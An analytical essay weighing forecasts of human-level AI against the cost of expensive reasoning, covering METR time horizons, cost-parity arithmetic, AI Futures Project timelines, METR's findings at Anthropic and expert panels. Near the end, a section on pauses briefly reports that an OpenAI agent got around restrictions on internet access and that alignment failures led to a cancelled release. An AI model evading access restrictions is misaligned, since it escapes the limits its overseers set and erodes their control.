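Many forecasts of human-level AI extend a trend in what AI can do without accounting for cost. Expensive reasoning could create a delay between when AI first does a job and when most people can afford to use it for that job. It could also slow the trend itself.

### A month of work by mid-2027

Forecasts often start from METR's chart of time horizons, which Understanding AI says is behind much of the impression that AI progress is accelerating. On that chart, GPT-3.5 could complete programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, GPT-5 three-hour tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, 12-hour tasks.

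The estimated growth rate of time horizons depends on the years included. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but 196 days for the whole record since 2019. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are somewhat longer. AISI gets 4.2 months for METR's horizon at an 80% success rate, and Anthropic says about four months.

In spring 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so forecasts of longer horizons extend the trend beyond the range METR can check.

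With that caution, the trend gives a date for a month of work. A person who works 2,000 hours a year works about 167 hours a month. Starting from 16 hours and doubling every four months, the horizon reaches 167 hours after

4 × log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 13.5 months,

or in June 2027 if the count starts in May 2026. Now suppose that the first AI to do a month of work costs ten times as much as a person. By the delay formula given earlier, its cost falls to a person's after 1 year if prices fall tenfold a year, or 1.4 years if they fall fivefold:

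| Doubling time | AI first does a month of work | Cost matches a person's, prices falling tenfold a year | Cost matches a person's, prices falling fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | February 2027 | February 2028 | August 2028 |
| 4 months (later readings) | June 2027 | June 2028 | November 2028 |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | February 2028 | February 2029 | July 2029 |

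Choosing one of METR's own trends over the other moves every date by about a year, roughly as much as a tenfold cost does.

The success rate matters almost as much, because a model with a 167-hour horizon fails half of its month-long tasks. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the horizon at an 80% success rate reached three hours in April 2026. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 5.8 doublings. If each doubling takes 4.2 months, AI would do a month of work fairly reliably in spring 2028, about ten months later than the date in the middle row.

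A tenfold cost is probably too pessimistic for tasks like METR's. Successful runs near a model's horizon have cost about 3% of what a person would charge. The hourly cost would have to rise more than fivefold with each doubling of the horizon to reach ten times a person's by 167 hours. In Greenblatt's case for easily checked tasks, it rises fourfold, which would bring the cost to 3.3 times a person's even if prices did not fall. Parity would then be six to nine months away. A tenfold cost is more plausible for messier work, where the model often takes a wrong turn and nobody notices for days.

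The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at 3.5 months and argues that at least one of three things must be true: AI will master METR's and Epoch AI's benchmarks without being AGI, the pace will slow significantly in 2026 or 2027, or AGI is on track for the late 2020s. Expensive reasoning complicates the third possibility, because AGI could exist by then and still cost too much to use for most of the work people do.

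### Which date matters inside an AI company

For AI research inside a company, the date when an AI can first do the work matters most. At $120 an hour, a month of a person's work costs about $20,000, so an AI that costs ten times as much would cost $200,000. OpenAI's heaviest users of inference spent over $7,000 a day at customer prices in the summer of 2026, or about $146,000 over a working month. A company that allows this would probably pay $200,000 for a month of good research, particularly if it could not hire anyone else.

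The company could also afford a lot of this work. Running a thousand of these systems would cost $200 million a month. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, or over $8 billion a month. It is less clear whether the company could spare enough chips from experiments and customers.

For the wider economy, the date of parity matters more, and it can come quickly. *AI #188*, an issue of thezvi's weekly AI newsletter, reports that OpenAI pitched GPT-6.1 Sol as approaching the quality of GPT-6 Astra about a month after Astra's release, at a fifth of the price ($2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens). But "approaching" is OpenAI's description of its own product, and a model that is slightly worse at each step can be much worse at a month-long task.

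### How the AI Futures Project handles running costs

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research very quickly. In December 2025 it published the *AI Futures Model*, which predicts when AI will reach milestones from full automation of coding to superintelligence. The model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expected less help from AI before that point.

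AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the coding milestone, the Automated Coder, as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's forecast moved earlier by a similar amount. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) reports that the group's timelines had become slightly shorter again.

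The original forecasting model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. These horizons don't distinguish between an AI model that got better at the same cost and one that reasons for longer, so the effect of longer reasoning has to be included in another part of the forecast.

The argument's effect on forecasts depends partly on how an Automated Coder is defined. A reader of the December post imagined that developers might achieve AGI in 2028 but be unable to deploy it economically until 2030, or achieve an Automated Coder in 2031 but be unable to deploy it economically until 2035. One of the model's creators replied that, because the definition already includes efficiency, the group would say the second case has a very expensive replication of the Automated Coder's abilities in 2031 and the Automated Coder itself in 2035.

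The reader's dates require very high initial costs. If prices fall by 90% a year, as the reader assumed, a two-year gap means AGI is 100 times too expensive at first, and a four-year gap means the Automated Coder is 10,000 times too expensive. Gaps that long are possible for an extreme demonstration but hard to reconcile with any of the measured costs of completed software work.

The definition of an Automated Coder includes efficiency, so a system that nobody can afford to use doesn't count as one. But a forecast of when the Automated Coder arrives then leaves out the period that matters for the argument about slower takeoff. If the forecast is 2035, a company could have spent the previous four years using an expensive version on its most important problems.

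The rest of the effect comes from the creator's choice of doubling time. Their median for the current doubling time was 5.5 months, longer than METR's recent data suggested, partly to allow for the chance that recent progress was temporary. With that doubling time, the illustration above reaches a month of work in November 2027 instead of June. The creator would have chosen a longer doubling time if they had not thought that a large majority of the relevant recent gains came from sources other than inference scaling.

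The main evidence offered was that GPT-4o levels off at tasks of about ten minutes, however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 can do tasks of more than two hours. No practical amount of extra inference on GPT-4o could make up that difference. But this comparison doesn't show how much GPT-5 depends on long reasoning, because GPT-4o wasn't trained to use it.

The creator also pointed to falling costs. Within about two months, Anthropic's models needed only a fifth as many tokens to reach a high score on SWE-bench Verified. The newer model cost up to 1.7 times as much per token, so the cost of reaching that score fell at least threefold. The creator acknowledged that this was only one data point.

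### What METR found inside Anthropic

These forecasts changed abruptly in November 2026. On 5 November, METR published an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, for which it had access to internal data and interviewed staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

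Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI but considered that figure very uncertain. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive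 before 2028.

Their simpler methods extend trends in the quality of AI's research judgement, the productivity gains staff report from AI, and the share of Anthropic's research that AI can do. Most of these give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to parameter settings that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. None of the trends measures what an AI researcher costs to run, so the cost of reasoning affects these forecasts only if it has already affected the trends.

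METR's findings are probably the strongest evidence so far that AI can speed up research inside a company even when its reasoning is expensive. If METR is right, Anthropic's models are already useful enough at their current running costs to make a large difference to the company's research. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

However, outsiders can't check most of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR as saying that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR also warns that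 its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

METR saw no significant limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. That list doesn't include inference compute. METR had data on how much Anthropic spends on running agents, but its public conclusions don't cover whether newer models' higher scores come from longer reasoning.

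This could matter because Anthropic has not released several of the models behind the new estimate. A company can use an internal model at a price that no customer would pay. Some of the progress earlier in 2026 had already come with higher prices. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times more, which suggests that it is about five times larger. If so, its gains are expensive to use even without longer reasoning.

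Not everyone moved as far as the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That disagreement is small compared with the change in Lifland's median, which moved from about 2030 to 2027 after one report. A forecast that can move three years in a few months should have wide error bars, including on the late side.

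### Why Ord and Epoch AI expect progress to slow

Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+" and perhaps a little in 2026. He thinks developers could still scale up reinforcement learning tenfold twice more. He considers the second increase possible because GPT-4.5 had already shown that they could afford a training run of that size. He expects new data centres to help for a while too. After that, he thinks more compute might contribute about half as much to progress as people had expected.

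Rapid progress in 2026 therefore doesn't refute Ord. He also said he would not be surprised if METR's horizons kept rising partly because developers spent more on inference, since a test that ignores cost would not reveal the problem. METR's findings at Anthropic fit part of his account, because METR attributes the acceleration to something other than faster growth in training compute. But he did not predict that AI's help with research would speed up progress this much. Progress as a whole may not slow, even if he is right that compute is contributing less.

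Epoch AI instead predicts a slowdown because larger amounts of compute take longer to build. A company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but a new data centre takes one to two years and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use. Investors also want to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, so the delays accumulate. OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if its stock of compute kept growing 2.2-fold a year, but Epoch AI expects the longer delays to push that to around 2035.

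A developer could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of its chips, but that would leave fewer chips for experiments and for running models. If the first human-level systems need a lot of reasoning, slower growth in the chip supply would keep those systems scarce for longer.

Lead times would slow a takeoff in 2027 much less than one in the 2030s, because a company that builds a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 will run it mostly on chips that it or its suppliers have already ordered. Epoch AI also acknowledges that lead times might grow only half as fast as it estimates, and that enough political will or automation could shorten them. Investors may also be less hesitant, since AI revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected. Todd reports that superforecasters, people with unusually good records on geopolitical questions,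 expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies had passed that by July.

### Why expert panels give dates around 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute got much later dates for AGI when it surveyed AI experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

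According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the definition requires the AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times what a person costs. An AI researcher that costs 50 times as much as a person would therefore not count, however good it was.

But the cost limit explains very little of the gap between 2027 and 2050. If the first system with the required abilities costs 100 times as much as a person, its price must fall 20-fold before it qualifies, which takes 1.3 years if prices fall tenfold a year and 1.9 years if they fall fivefold. Even at 10,000 times as much, the wait is three to five years. Most of the panel must therefore expect AI to take much longer to acquire the abilities, or to spread from programming and mathematics to the rest of professional work.

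The panel's recent record gives some reason to doubt those late dates. Todd, a panel member, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Most panellists expected METR's horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, eight months later than it did. Todd predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most, but it had reached 94% by September.

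However, Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now. AI's abilities have grown faster than most people predicted, but its economic effects have not. Expensive reasoning would produce that pattern, but so would unreliable models or companies that take years to change how they work. Cost is unlikely to be the main explanation, because much AI work is already cheap.

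### Pauses that could look like slower progress

Anyone who checks Ord's forecast in 2027 will also have to allow for companies slowing down for safety reasons rather than because of the cost of inference. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused most training and use of its most capable models after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. It also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which thezvi attributes to alignment failures.

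A two-week delay is too short to show up in the data. With horizons doubling every four months, it would shorten them by about 8%. It would also lower scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about half a point, well within the margin of error. A three-month delay would shorten horizons by about 40% and lower index scores by 3.5 points, which could easily be mistaken for the slowdown Ord expects.

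When a company withholds releases, public scores can flatten even while its internal progress continues. The autumn's interruptions seem to have been fairly short. *AI #196*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI had released new versions of Astra and Sol by late November.

Longer slowdowns are possible, since Amodei and other company leaders have called for the industry to pace itself. OpenAI has proposed measuring that pace by perplexity in pre-training, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. A limit based on perplexity would restrain pre-training but not longer reasoning, so developers might rely more on reasoning to keep improving their models. The first human-level system would then more likely be expensive to run.

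Comparing models at a fixed cost per task would help separate these causes. If scores keep rising when developers can spend any amount but level off at a fixed cost, progress has come to depend on more expensive answers. If training paused, scores would level off in both cases.
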